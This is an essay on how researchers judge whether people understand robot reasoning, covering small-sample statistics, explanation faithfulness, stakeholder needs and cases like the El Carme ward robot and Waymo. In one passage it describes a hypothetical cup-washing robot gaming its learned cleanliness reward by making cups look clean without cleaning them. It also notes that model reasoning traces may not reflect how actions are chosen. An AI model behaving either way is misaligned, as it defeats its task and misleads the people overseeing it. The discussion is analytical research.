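# Human Understanding of AI Reasoning in Robotics Case Studies

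## Robotics case studies and the idea of understanding a robot

For research purposes, understanding a robot means being able to explain why it acts as it does and predict what it will do next. According to many studies of robots and other automated decision systems, people need this understanding before they can rely on a study's conclusions. An ordinary moment on a hospital ward illustrates this requirement.

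At El Carme, a publicly owned care centre in Spain, a wheeled robot patrolled a ward of mostly elderly patients. It alerted staff when it found someone on the floor, a frail patient standing alone, or a closed door that staff wanted open so they could watch the patient. Suppose the robot finds a closed door. Every phone on the shift vibrates and shows the room, the type of alert and a picture from the robot's camera. A nurse who is busy with another patient has to decide whether to walk down the corridor.

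The right decision depends partly on how the robot judges that a door is closed, which it does without detecting the door itself. According to *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (2025), the navigation software tries to compute a path from a spot in front of the doorway to a spot just inside the room. If it finds no path, the system treats the door as closed. A trolley parked across the doorway would presumably set off the same alert. A nurse who knows the rule may think of a trolley when looking at the picture, which a nurse who believes the robot recognises doors by sight probably won't. A button labelled "explain me more" gives the rule in one sentence. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants on this ward over five weeks and quizzed them on rules like this one.

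### Case studies and their few trials

The El Carme work is a robotics case study, a report on one robot or decision system that researchers try on a few tasks or at a few sites and use to draw wider conclusions. Large numbers in such a report can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The El Carme robot made 7,656 room visits, but only three patients fell during the deployment, each time while the robot was idle or in another room, so the deployment did not really test whether it detects falls.

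Laboratory studies are more controlled but still run few trials. Much of this work concerns manipulation, in which robots grasp, place or fold things. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual evaluation at 10 to 60 trials, and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) gives 20 to 30 real-world trials as typical. Trials are few because somebody has to watch the arm, score each attempt and put the objects back afterward. A failed attempt can also break something, and conditions drift from one day or site to the next. Simulation is much cheaper, but a simulator that models contact or wet surfaces badly will give misleading scores.

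In *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) calculate how little such numbers can establish. If a robot succeeds in a share p of n independent trials, the standard error of that share (roughly, how far it tends to stray from the robot's true success rate) is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With 10 successes in 20 trials, the standard error is 0.11. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so the true rate could lie anywhere from 28% to 72%. Telling a robot that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 trials of each, if the test is to detect the difference four times in five and raise a false alarm at most one time in twenty. A robot with no failures in 20 trials could still, at 95% confidence, have a failure rate as high as 13.9%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, estimates that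 measuring one success rate to within ten points either way takes about 100 real trials. It adds that for claims about objects new to the robot, the relevant sample size is the number of objects.

Finer scoring helps because a pass-or-fail scale gives the same zero to a robot that finishes nine tenths of a task and a robot that never moves. Snyder and colleagues score progress instead and stop as soon as they have enough evidence, which takes up to 70% fewer trials than a fixed-size test. Even so, most case studies will probably continue to rely on a few dozen trials, and explaining why the robot behaves as it does seems an attractive way to make up for the limited evidence.

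### What "the robot's reasoning" can refer to

An account of a robot's reasoning describes different things depending on the robot's policy, which is roboticists' term for the part of its software that turns what it senses into what it does. Policies come in very different forms.

A planner that follows explicit rules works from a model written by its designers, which specifies the states the world can be in, the actions available, and what each action changes. It searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. State machines and behaviour trees are closely related to such planners. A state machine lists the modes a robot can be in and the events that move it between them. The El Carme robot has one, with modes for patrolling, pausing and recovering from a fault. A behaviour tree is a branching structure of conditions and actions that the robot runs through repeatedly. For systems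 like these, "reasoning" has a fairly definite meaning. It is the rule that applied and the conditions that made it apply. The algorithm in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) uses this by building a causal model from the tree's structure to answer questions about why the robot did or did not do something.

An exact record of a robot's reasoning can still be useless to the person reading it. A planner can explain its choices from its internal model, but according to the review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), this works only for people who already know that model in detail, including how the robot organises its knowledge and breaks up a task. Rules also seldom cover the whole robot. To spot a fall, the El Carme machine first runs a pose detector, a learned component that finds hips and shoulders in the camera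 image, then applies a hand-written rule about their height above the floor. If the detector mistook a heap of blankets for hips, a nurse could understand the rule and still not know why the mistake happened.

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by practice instead of following written rules. The robot, or a simulated copy of it, tries actions, a reward signal scores the results, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time. The resulting policy is often a neural network that turns sensor readings into movements without any intermediate step a person would recognise as a rule. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, observe that such a system explains little about an action beyond the fact that it should maximise the cumulative reward.

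"Its reasoning" might then mean the reward the designers chose, the network's estimate of how much reward each action will bring, or the features of the scene that drive that estimate. These can give different accounts of the same movement. Gao and colleagues imagine a cup-washing robot whose reward comes from a model trained to judge cleanliness. Training may well produce a policy that makes the cup look clean without cleaning it. We would describe this robot as washing cups if we went by what the designers wanted, but as making cups look clean if we went by what was rewarded. Sakai and Nagai list methods for explaining such policies. Some replace the network with a program people can read, and others split the expected reward into its sources, so that an engineer could see, for instance, that speed outweighed caution in a particular choice. If the system also uses a model of its environment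 to look ahead, explaining it is much like explaining a planner.

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on large collections of images and text, then train it further on recorded robot demonstrations. Some of these models write text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they act. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes this think-then-act order as common to most such models and the reasoning's role in the decision as underexplored.

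The traces vary a good deal. The driving model trained in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) writes a description of the scene, a justification for the move, and a short command such as "yield" or "turn right". Other models produce visual traces. *LightNav-0* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, lists some that mark waypoints on the camera image and others that predict the next frames of video. The model in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) learns from reasoning traces during training but need not write one when it acts, so a person watching it may have no trace to read.

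With these models, "reasoning" can mean the text on the screen or the computation inside the network, and the text may not accurately reflect the computation. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves what the robot does, and faithful if it reflects the process through which the policy selects its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. In their example, a car encounters a fallen tree, writes that the tree blocks the lane, and changes lanes. If the written reasoning is faithful, the same car should drive straight on when the tree is removed.

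### Explanations and the people who receive them

An explanation of a robot, broadly defined, is anything that researchers or the robot present to a person to convey why the robot acts as it does, such as a text, picture, rule or video. Sakai and Nagai use a narrower definition, the answer to a "why" question, and illustrate it with a household robot. A user asks for a cold fizzy drink and the robot heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The user may want to know what it is doing (fetching the drink from the pantry), how that will produce a cold drink (it will add ice), or why it didn't go to the refrigerator (the user's brother drank the one in there this morning). *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) gives similar sample questions for a kitchen robot, such as why the apple and not the pear, or why it ignored a request to cut the fruit. People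 mostly ask when the robot does something they didn't expect.

In *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots*, Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera (2024) reviewed the methods that let robots explain themselves and found no consensus on what explainability means and no robust way to assess it. Readers therefore need to check how each study uses the word.

A faithful explanation reflects the process that actually produced the action. The sentence behind the El Carme button is faithful because a failed path search does produce the alert. An explanation that the robot looks for a flat vertical surface, one of the wrong answers in the staff quiz, would have been just as easy to write, and nurses would have had no reason to doubt it. Plausibility is therefore no evidence of faithfulness, and checking for faithfulness requires access to the robot's workings or experiments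 on its behaviour.

A mental model is a person's own picture of how the robot works, which the person uses to predict what it will do. According to *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI* (2025), the time to explain is when this mental model doesn't match the robot's actual state. The nurse who thinks the alert means the robot saw a door has such a mismatch, because the robot has only failed to find a path.

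Researchers cannot see a person's mental model of a robot, so they ask about it. Objective understanding is how well a person answers questions about the robot that have right answers. Gebellí and colleagues asked the ward staff how the robot detects closed doors and gave them five options, one of them correct. Subjective understanding is how well a person says they understand the robot, which the staff rated from 1 to 7 in the same questionnaire. The two scores can differ, as they did on the ward. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) surveyed 97 user studies of AI explanations and found that explanations tend to raise subjective understanding, while their effect on objective understanding is mixed. They list 22 studies that measured subjective understanding and 25 that measured objective understanding, but only nine that measured both. A claim that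 explanations "improved understanding" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which one the study measured.

### Three kinds of validity

That last problem is one of construct validity, meaning whether a study measures what it is meant to measure. A study that reports on "understanding" but collected only ratings from 1 to 7 has measured something closer to confidence. Gebellí and colleagues checked their own ratings by comparing each person's average rating over six specific topics with their overall rating, and found a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This supports the topic ratings as a measure of how well people feel they understand, but it doesn't show whether the staff's understanding was correct.

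Internal validity concerns whether the stated cause produced the result. Gao and colleagues describe a method that adds a small, fast correcting network on top of a vision-language-action model. Successes on four real-world tasks rose from 50 in 120 trials to 116 in 120. But the method also gave the robot extra practice on the real tasks, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the correcting network alone.

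External validity is whether a result holds elsewhere. In one simulated benchmark that Gao and colleagues cite, changing the camera position cut the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, from 95.3% to 16.8%. Results also depend on people and places. When patients and staff from a palliative unit moved onto the El Carme ward, use of the robot dropped noticeably. Laboratory experiments can control such factors, which favours internal validity, while field studies are more realistic, which favours external validity. Long-term field studies are rare. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* cites a 2016 review in which only 5 of 96 studies of people and robots had anyone meet the robot more than once.

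### The order of the work

Anyone who runs or judges a study of whether people understand a robot has to ask first whether that understanding is needed, since there is a serious case that good test results for the robot are enough. If it is needed, they must decide who has to understand what, because a ward nurse and a safety inspector need to know different things about the same robot. They then need to check that the robot's explanation matches what drives its actions, because people who learn a false explanation well only become more confident in an error. After that, it makes sense to test whether people can predict the robot's actions or name its goal, whether they can spot a faulty plan, and whether their understanding holds up while they work alongside the robot. The choices about participants, controls and scoring depend on those tests, and so does any judgement of how far the results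 support the study's conclusions.

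## Why understanding is treated as part of the evidence

Whether a study has to show that people understand its robot depends on what the study claims. If researchers report that an arm folded 46 of 50 towels, a reader can accept the result without knowing how the arm decides where to grip. If they also call the arm's software explainable, they are claiming that people can understand it, and the folding results are not evidence of that.

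### Claims about people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, compare an explanation to a signal. A developer who publishes a robot's decision rules, or a picture of the pixels that influenced its grip, has sent a signal, but this doesn't show that anybody received it or understood it correctly. Unless someone confirms that, they argue, "explainable" AI is no different from any other kind. Developers often skip this step because the explanation looks clear, perhaps because it is short or in plain English. The sentence behind the El Carme door button is short and plain too, but a nurse could read it without realising that a parked trolley may set off the alert.

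To find out how often researchers check, the team worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a database of published papers and preprints. The search returned 18,254 papers on explainable AI, but only 253 had terms in the title or abstract suggesting that people took part in an evaluation. Three scorers read each of the 253 and found that 128 had tested the method on people, 109 had not, and 16 were off topic. The 128 make up 0.7% of all the papers the search returned. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30% or 40%.

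The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. A paper joined the 253 only if a word such as "human" or "user" came just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". The list leaves out "study", so the search would have missed an abstract that mentions only "a user study with 40 participants", as well as any paper that describes its test only in the body text. The 18,254 also include papers that arguably need no such test, such as those that use explanations to make scientific discoveries, although Suh and colleagues think these are few. The figure also doesn't measure robotics research, because a paper on explainable robots counted only if it also used a phrase like "explainable AI".

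Other counts are higher. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five evaluated with users. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found user studies in 11%. They used a language model to read the papers, and checked only 25 of its answers, 88% of which agreed with their own reading. They also left out conferences on human–computer interaction, where user studies are more common. A tenth to a fifth is therefore a fairer estimate for machine-learning conferences than 0.7%, but most papers offering an explanation method still have no evidence from people.

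Even a study with participants may support a weaker claim than the one it makes. *Why Did the Robot Cross the Road?* (Taschdjian, 2020) asked 120 online workers to pick the best of a robot's explanations for folding a shirt inside out. About half the choices were written explanations rather than pictures or charts. This shows something about what people prefer, but not whether any of them could predict which shirt the robot would get wrong next.

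The signal argument has a limit that its supporters say little about. Suh and colleagues point out that no pharmaceutical company would distribute a drug based only on biological theory and mouse trials, and ask why anyone should release an untested explanation. The comparison is good, but a drug trial measures whether patients get better, not whether anyone understands the drug. Suh and colleagues want an outcome test for explanations. A roboticist could agree completely and still think that a robot whose makers never call it explainable needs only a test of how well it performs.

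### Success on the wrong cue

The best-known reason for checking how a model gets good results comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of dying, so that hospitals could treat those patients as outpatients. One method produced rules that people could read, including one under which a history of asthma lowered the risk.

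The pattern was real because doctors consider asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk, treat them aggressively and often admit them to intensive care. Asthmatics also tend to seek help sooner. The extra care brought their death rate below that of other patients, and a hospital that sent them home on the model's advice would have removed that care.

The most accurate model was a neural network, which nobody could read in this way. Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, reasons that if the rule-based method learned the asthma pattern, the network probably did too. The team might have removed that one pattern, but it had no way of knowing what other bad patterns the rules had failed to reveal. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers therefore never put the network into use, even though it was accurate on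 test data. They used logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. (Taschdjian, who uses the case to justify explanations from robots, has the rule-based model winning, but its role was to expose the problem.)

The test results could not have revealed the mistake, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the patients in the training data. Asthma therefore predicted survival in both groups, and a larger test set of the same kind would only have confirmed the pattern more firmly. A trial that let the network decide who stayed in hospital would have exposed the mistake, but it would have harmed asthmatic patients. Reading the rule revealed it sooner, without harming anyone.

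Whether the pattern is wrong depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) later showed a readable model that had learned the same asthma pattern and similar ones for heart disease and chest pain. The model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to know who will die given the care people actually get, but it needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose treatment.

Robots that learn from recorded demonstrations easily pick up cues of this sort, because somebody has to record every demonstration and the recordings tend to look alike. For example, in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot had to pull a target book from a shelf with either a horizontal or a vertical motion, depending on whether another book was stacked above it. The demonstrations showed both motions equally often, but each appeared more often with one background colour. The researchers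 then tested the robot against a white background, which had mostly accompanied the horizontal pull, and varied the number and position of the other books.

The robot failed in some of these trials, and two diagnostic methods gave different explanations. One trained a classifier to tell failed states from successful ones and identified the stacked book, which was present during failures but did not cause them. The other traced failures back to the demonstrations that had caused them and identified horizontal pulls filmed against white. Rebalancing the training data based on the second finding gave a success rate of 84%. Ordinary trials were enough to show that something was wrong, but knowing the cause mattered for the repair, and the stacked book would have been a believable wrong answer.

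The same weakness affects vision-language-action models. According to *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), such models often act on the viewpoint or background instead of the instruction, and how often they do so depends on the underlying image-and-text model. In the networks the researchers examined, this visual shortcut entered in the early layers, and later layers corrected it to varying degrees by bringing in the instruction. The researchers also devised a measure of the network's internal activity that correlates with this behaviour and can be taken without moving a robot. A retraining method based on the work often removed the shortcut, both in simulation and on real robots.

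A sceptic could reply that this requires only better tests, not understanding, because a robot's reliance on a shortcut would show up in its success rate when the background or camera position changed. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) takes roughly this approach. It uses counterfactual tests of task and camera view to measure reliance on shortcuts, and a benchmark with deliberate visual changes to measure robustness. Its improved model succeeded 69.1% of the time on that benchmark, 11.4 percentage points above the best alternative.

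I think the sceptic is right whenever researchers know which cue to vary. But a kitchen has far more features than anyone can vary one by one, and someone who knows what drives the policy, usually a developer, can choose the few that matter. Nothing in the bookshelf case suggests that the owner of the books needs to know about background colours, unless the developers leave the fault in.

### What fifty clean runs can show

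Small samples are another reason to look at the reasoning. Suppose a robot completes 50 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, np is about 3, so p is about 3/n.

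Under what drug-safety specialists call the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a robot's failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs, if none of them failed. For 50 clean runs, that gives 6% (the exact answer is 5.8%). A robot that fails on average once in every 17 attempts would complete 50 runs without a failure about one time in twenty. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. One failure among the 50 raises the bound to about 9%.

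*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of treatments, describes the approximation as suitable for samples above 30. It also advises anyone who reads "no adverse events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. This question matters for the El Carme robot because it never had a fall in view, so its sample size for fall detection is zero, however many rooms it visited.

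The bound also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of a particular age or sex. If only 10 of the 50 trials involved glass objects, the failure rate on glass could be as high as 26%. If all 50 trials took place on one afternoon with the same five cups, they were not really independent, and the uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

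Knowing how a robot decides can add information that the trials don't contain. At El Carme, the robot treats a failed path search as a sign of a closed door, so we can expect a false alert when a trolley blocks the doorway, even if that never happened during the trials. Researchers can then ask how often people leave trolleys in doorways, which is easier to answer than a question about the robot because anyone can count them. Knowing how the robot decides also helps researchers judge which trials count as the same. The colour of a door should make no difference to a path search, so trials with white doors are evidence about blue ones.

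This benefit can be counted as extra trials. Suppose an engineer's knowledge of the mechanism justifies as much confidence as 100 additional clean runs. The bound then falls from 6% (3/50) to 2% (3/150). All of that improvement comes from the 100 assumed runs, and the 50 real runs do very little to check the assumption. If the engineer's explanation of the mechanism is wrong, as the first diagnosis of the bookshelf robot was, the 2% bound is wrong too.

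Some failures also can't be predicted from an explanation of the robot's reasoning. For instance, engineers can't learn from the fall alarm's height rule how often the pose detector is wrong. They can only learn that from test images. The explanation also doesn't cover physical problems such as a worn gripper or a wet floor. Where parts of a robot follow explicit rules, engineers can sometimes check every possible case mathematically instead of testing a sample, but people then have to judge whether the rule they checked is the one they wanted.

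### When results are enough

Some medical ethicists think evidence that something works should take priority over understanding how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anybody knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though it is still uncertain why it works. In both cases, the evidence that the drug helped was better than any theory of how it worked.

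Plausible medical theories, meanwhile, have led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed otherwise. Researchers expected large doses of vitamins to protect people, but one trial in people at high risk of lung cancer stopped early because those who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died more often. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although nearly all start with a theory of why they should work.

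On this view, choosing a less accurate system because people can follow it leads to more deaths and needs a justification, which the asthma case doesn't provide. The model correctly predicted who dies under standard care, which its data could support. The mistake would have been to use it for a different question, and the remedy is to test a system on the exact decision it will make, approve it for that decision only, and keep monitoring it afterward.

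Caruana's remark about insurers makes much the same point, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. They still differ on how anyone would notice that the question had changed. In the pneumonia project, the researchers noticed because they could read a rule. Blackman reviewed the medical arguments on both sides in 2025 and found a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation. A doctor who takes a recommendation as one input can still catch some errors that an autonomous system would act on.

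Large randomised trials also justify using medical treatments whose mechanism is unknown. A robot study with 30 attempts in one laboratory does not provide comparable evidence. Driverless cars are probably the closest robotics has to a drug with a long record.

Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, updated its safety figures on September 24. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five urban areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same places. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries (841 fewer) and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (55 fewer, or about 3 instead of 58). The human comparison excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also corrects the injury figures for the roughly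 one-third of injury crashes that go unreported to the police.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, did its own analysis of Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts in those years, so the researchers read the federal crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places and years. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. Austin was the exception, with a rate 4% above that of human drivers, but the sample there was small.

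Establishing any of this didn't require examining the driving software's internals. There is a good answer to whether these cars, on these streets, hurt fewer people than human drivers would, and explaining how the network weighs a cyclist against a parked van wouldn't improve that answer much.

More miles will fill some of the gaps in Waymo's safety record, but not all of them. The company has not yet driven far enough to analyse fatal crashes on their own, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. By the rule of three, even 271 million miles without a fatal crash would rule out only rates above about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the rate for human drivers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's cars avoided freeways during the IIHS study period and that they often run empty, which lowers the injury count because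 fewer people are on board. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations and play down rare situations, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

A bigger difficulty is that evidence of this kind arrives late. The cars had to be deployed before there were any driverless miles to count, and for that decision Waymo relies on a separate safety case, using the crash record as a check afterward. IIHS could also calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, and its president doubts that the present reporting system could keep track of a large expansion.

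Most robot case studies are in the position Waymo was in before its first driverless mile. The argument from medicine implies that researchers should run more trials and claim less until they have. It does not support a study that has neither a large record nor an account of how the robot works.

### Explanations that change a decision

A third position is that an explanation's value depends on its outcomes. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman proposes that anyone who offers a new explanation method should name a task it improves and say how people will use it. She observes that studies often find that explanations barely improve decisions, without establishing whether the explanation was poor or the task left no room for improvement.

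Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate these possibilities with three quantities: the most any decision-maker could gain from the explanation, the part of that gain the people in question don't already achieve unaided, and the gain they actually make when they get the explanation, which takes an experiment to measure.

The door alerts at El Carme can illustrate the method, with invented numbers. Suppose that of every ten alerts, seven are closed doors and three are trolleys. Walking to the room takes a nurse two minutes, and ignoring a closed door does as much harm as losing ten minutes. A nurse who can't tell the cases apart should walk every time, which takes 20 minutes. A nurse who can always tell them apart walks seven times and needs 14 minutes, so no explanation can save more than six. If nurses already spot two trolleys out of three in the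 photograph, they need 16 minutes, and an explanation can save at most two. Now suppose an experiment finds that nurses with the "explain me more" button need 15. The button saves only one minute, but that is half of what was available.

Hullman also finds that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from most explanations, because they contain no information about the world that wasn't already in the inputs. Explanations help real people because people overlook things in the inputs, and how much they help depends on what those people already know.

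Practice falls far short of this. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44.1% didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and 38.2% had trouble fitting explanations into their work. About three-quarters still said the explanations had helped at least moderately, though the team cautions that people who like explanations may have been more likely to respond. The team also exempts research on the inner workings of models, where understanding is the goal and doesn't need to lead to a decision.

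Readers of Hullman's post raised objections that also apply to robots. One pointed out that a radiologist who must answer for mistakes may sensibly refuse a tool that can't be questioned, however accurate it is. Another thought that people subject to an automated decision deserve an explanation out of respect, even if it improves nothing, and in some settings the law requires one. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where the decision problem is badly specified.

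That concession matters because the asthma rule is such a case. The rule was accurate, so an explanation would not have improved the pneumonia model's predictions of deaths. The explanation was valuable because it showed that accuracy in predicting deaths was the wrong measure of the model.

### Which claims need human understanding

The arguments above support different demands on different claims, and a single robot study often makes several claims at once.

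| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Who has to understand the robot's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeded in 46 of 50 trials | A complete count, failures included | Nobody |
| It fails less often than people, or than an older system, in the same conditions | Enough trials of both, scored the same way | Nobody |
| It will work in homes or on objects outside the test | Trials on a fair sample of them | The researchers, if they can't run those trials |
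| It succeeds because it follows the instruction | Experiments that change the instruction and keep the scene fixed | The researchers |
| Its explanations make it understandable | Tests of the people who will receive them | Those people |
| Its explanations help staff | Staff decisions with and without them | Staff, as far as the decision requires |
| It is safe because a person can step in | Tests of whether that person sees failures coming in time | That person |

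Readers usually want a case study to show whether the robot will work in other homes and with other objects, but this is the claim that a few dozen trials support least. Researchers who can't run more trials may instead offer an account of the robot's reasoning. The conclusion then depends partly on that account, which needs testing like any other evidence, starting with whether it predicts how the robot behaves when the cue it supposedly relies on changes.

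The El Carme robot visited rooms thousands of times, so staff could measure how reliable its door alerts are by checking a few hundred of them, without knowing how its path planning works. But the robot encountered no falls. Until it does, any confidence in its fall alarm has to come from staged tests and from knowing how the pose detector and the height rule behave.

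## Who has to understand the robot, and what they need to know

Studies often say that "users" or "humans" must understand a robot without saying which ones. At El Carme, that could mean the engineers who wrote the path search, the nurses who answer the alerts, a visitor who meets the robot in a corridor, or whoever investigates why no alarm went off while a patient lay on the floor. These people make different decisions about the robot, so an explanation that helps one of them may be useless to another. Researchers therefore have to name the group and the decision before they measure understanding.

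### Developers

Developers decide whether a robot is ready to leave the laboratory and what to repair first. Above all, they need to know when it will fail, and they ask why it did something mostly to find that out.

A robot's failures can be hard to see from outside. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2026), Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues worked with a car whose planner was a neural network that scored possible paths by how closely each resembled human driving. They rebuilt the network's last stage to first estimate the probabilities of named situations, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle", and then score the paths from those probabilities. A screen showed the probabilities to the safety driver, who sat at the wheel and could take over.

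On a private track, the car stopped for a cyclist in every test, but its "close to cyclist" reading stayed below 1%. The driver noticed and began switching on self-driving mode only at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the car's sensors had detected the cyclist, but nobody had set up the planner to account for cyclists. The planner had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had braked each time.

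The developers could not have made this diagnosis from the screen alone. The network recognised many of the named situations poorly, and on average fewer than one in four of its positive readings were correct, so a low reading for cyclists might have meant only that it had learned that label badly. But the low reading gave the team a reason to investigate, which a perfect record of stops had not.

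### Operators

Operators use or supervise a robot while it works. They include the nurse with a phone, the safety driver, and anyone with a robot in the kitchen. They have to decide whether to rely on the robot or step in, often within seconds, so they need to know what it will do next and whether it is about to fail.

Knowing why a robot did something helps an operator when it changes what they expect the robot to do next. Kenny's car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone, and the driver blamed the zone. But the screen showed "close to another vehicle", because other cars were parked nearby. When the driver moved the car farther from them, it set off again. A driver who still blamed the zone would not have expected the car to stop near parked vehicles elsewhere.

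The largest collection of evidence on what people want to know is about household robots. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,893 questions from 100 people. Each participant watched four or five short videos of robots doing housework and read two reports of a robot's day, then wrote questions they would want the robot to be able to answer and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5.

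The most common questions, 21.4% of the total, were about details of what the robot had done, such as which ingredients it had put in a salad. Another 12.6% were about what else it could do, and 10.7% were about how well it had done the job. Why-questions, the subject of most research on explainable robots, made up 9.8%. Only 4.3% were about the robot's future actions, but the videos showed complete tasks, which gave people little reason to ask.

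Questions about possible problems, such as what happens if the robot drops a piece of clothing, made up only 6.1% of the total but had the highest average importance rating, 4.01. Why-questions averaged 3.58, the second lowest of the 12 categories. This suggests that people care more about when a robot will fail than about its reasons, but the gap is less than half a point and no category averaged below 3.5. The two concerns also overlap. One participant wanted to know why the robot had put the tools where it did because they wanted to be able to find the tools next time.

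People who rated their experience with robots as low devoted 23.3% of their questions to what the robot had done, compared with 15.7% among more experienced people, who asked more about possible difficulties and how the robot makes decisions. However, only 24 people were in the more experienced group, and only four of the 100 participants had ever programmed a robot, so the comparison is weak evidence about developers. Participants were also seeing each robot do each task for the first time, and staff who have worked with a robot for five weeks probably ask different questions.

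In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) measured how strongly surprise makes people want an explanation. They described kitchen scenes to 33 people from universities. In one scene, a user asks the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher, and the robot goes to open the dishwasher before picking up the cups from the table. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. In their fitted model, roughly four in ten people who were not surprised at all wanted an explanation, compared with about nine in ten at the middle of the scale.

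The participants also rated how useful different explanations were. Naming only the action or only the overall goal scored about 1.5 out of 5. Giving the circumstances that mattered for the choice, such as that the robot can't open the dishwasher with its hands full, scored 4.38. Adding an unnecessary step lowered the score to 4.06, and a long list of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88. These ratings are opinions, and an explanation that people find useful may not change how they work.

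Both studies also depend on questions that occur to people or that researchers put to them. A nurse who assumes the robot recognises doors by sight has no reason to ask about path searches, which are what the nurse most needs to know about. Researchers who want to know what operators need should start from the decisions operators make and use operators' questions as a supplement.

### Bystanders

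Bystanders have not chosen to use the robot, and nobody has trained them. To decide whether to walk on, wait or get out of the way, they need to know what the robot is doing and where it will go next, but rarely why.

A robot's short answer can be enough if it starts with the most informative steps. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2025) describes a study in which an on-screen robot explained its plan to someone who had come across it in a warehouse corridor and didn't know what it was doing. Robots usually recite such plans from the first step to the last, but this one began with the steps that best distinguished its real goal from the other goals the listener might suspect. "I will navigate to the central corridor" fits almost any goal, whereas "I will grab a red circle" rules many out.

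Ten people each worked through 12 scenarios, choosing the robot's goal from three options or answering that they didn't know. After hearing 20% of the plan, about two steps, they chose correctly 85% of the time, whereas a guess would have been right a third of the time. They needed to hear half of the plan to do as well when the robot recited it backwards, and nearly all of it when the robot started from the beginning. The participants had received a thorough introduction to everything the robot could do, which a real passer-by would not have.

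### Accident investigators

An investigator decides what caused an accident and what has to change. They usually need to know why the robot did something on one occasion, and they have to find out afterward, when nobody can watch the robot do it again.

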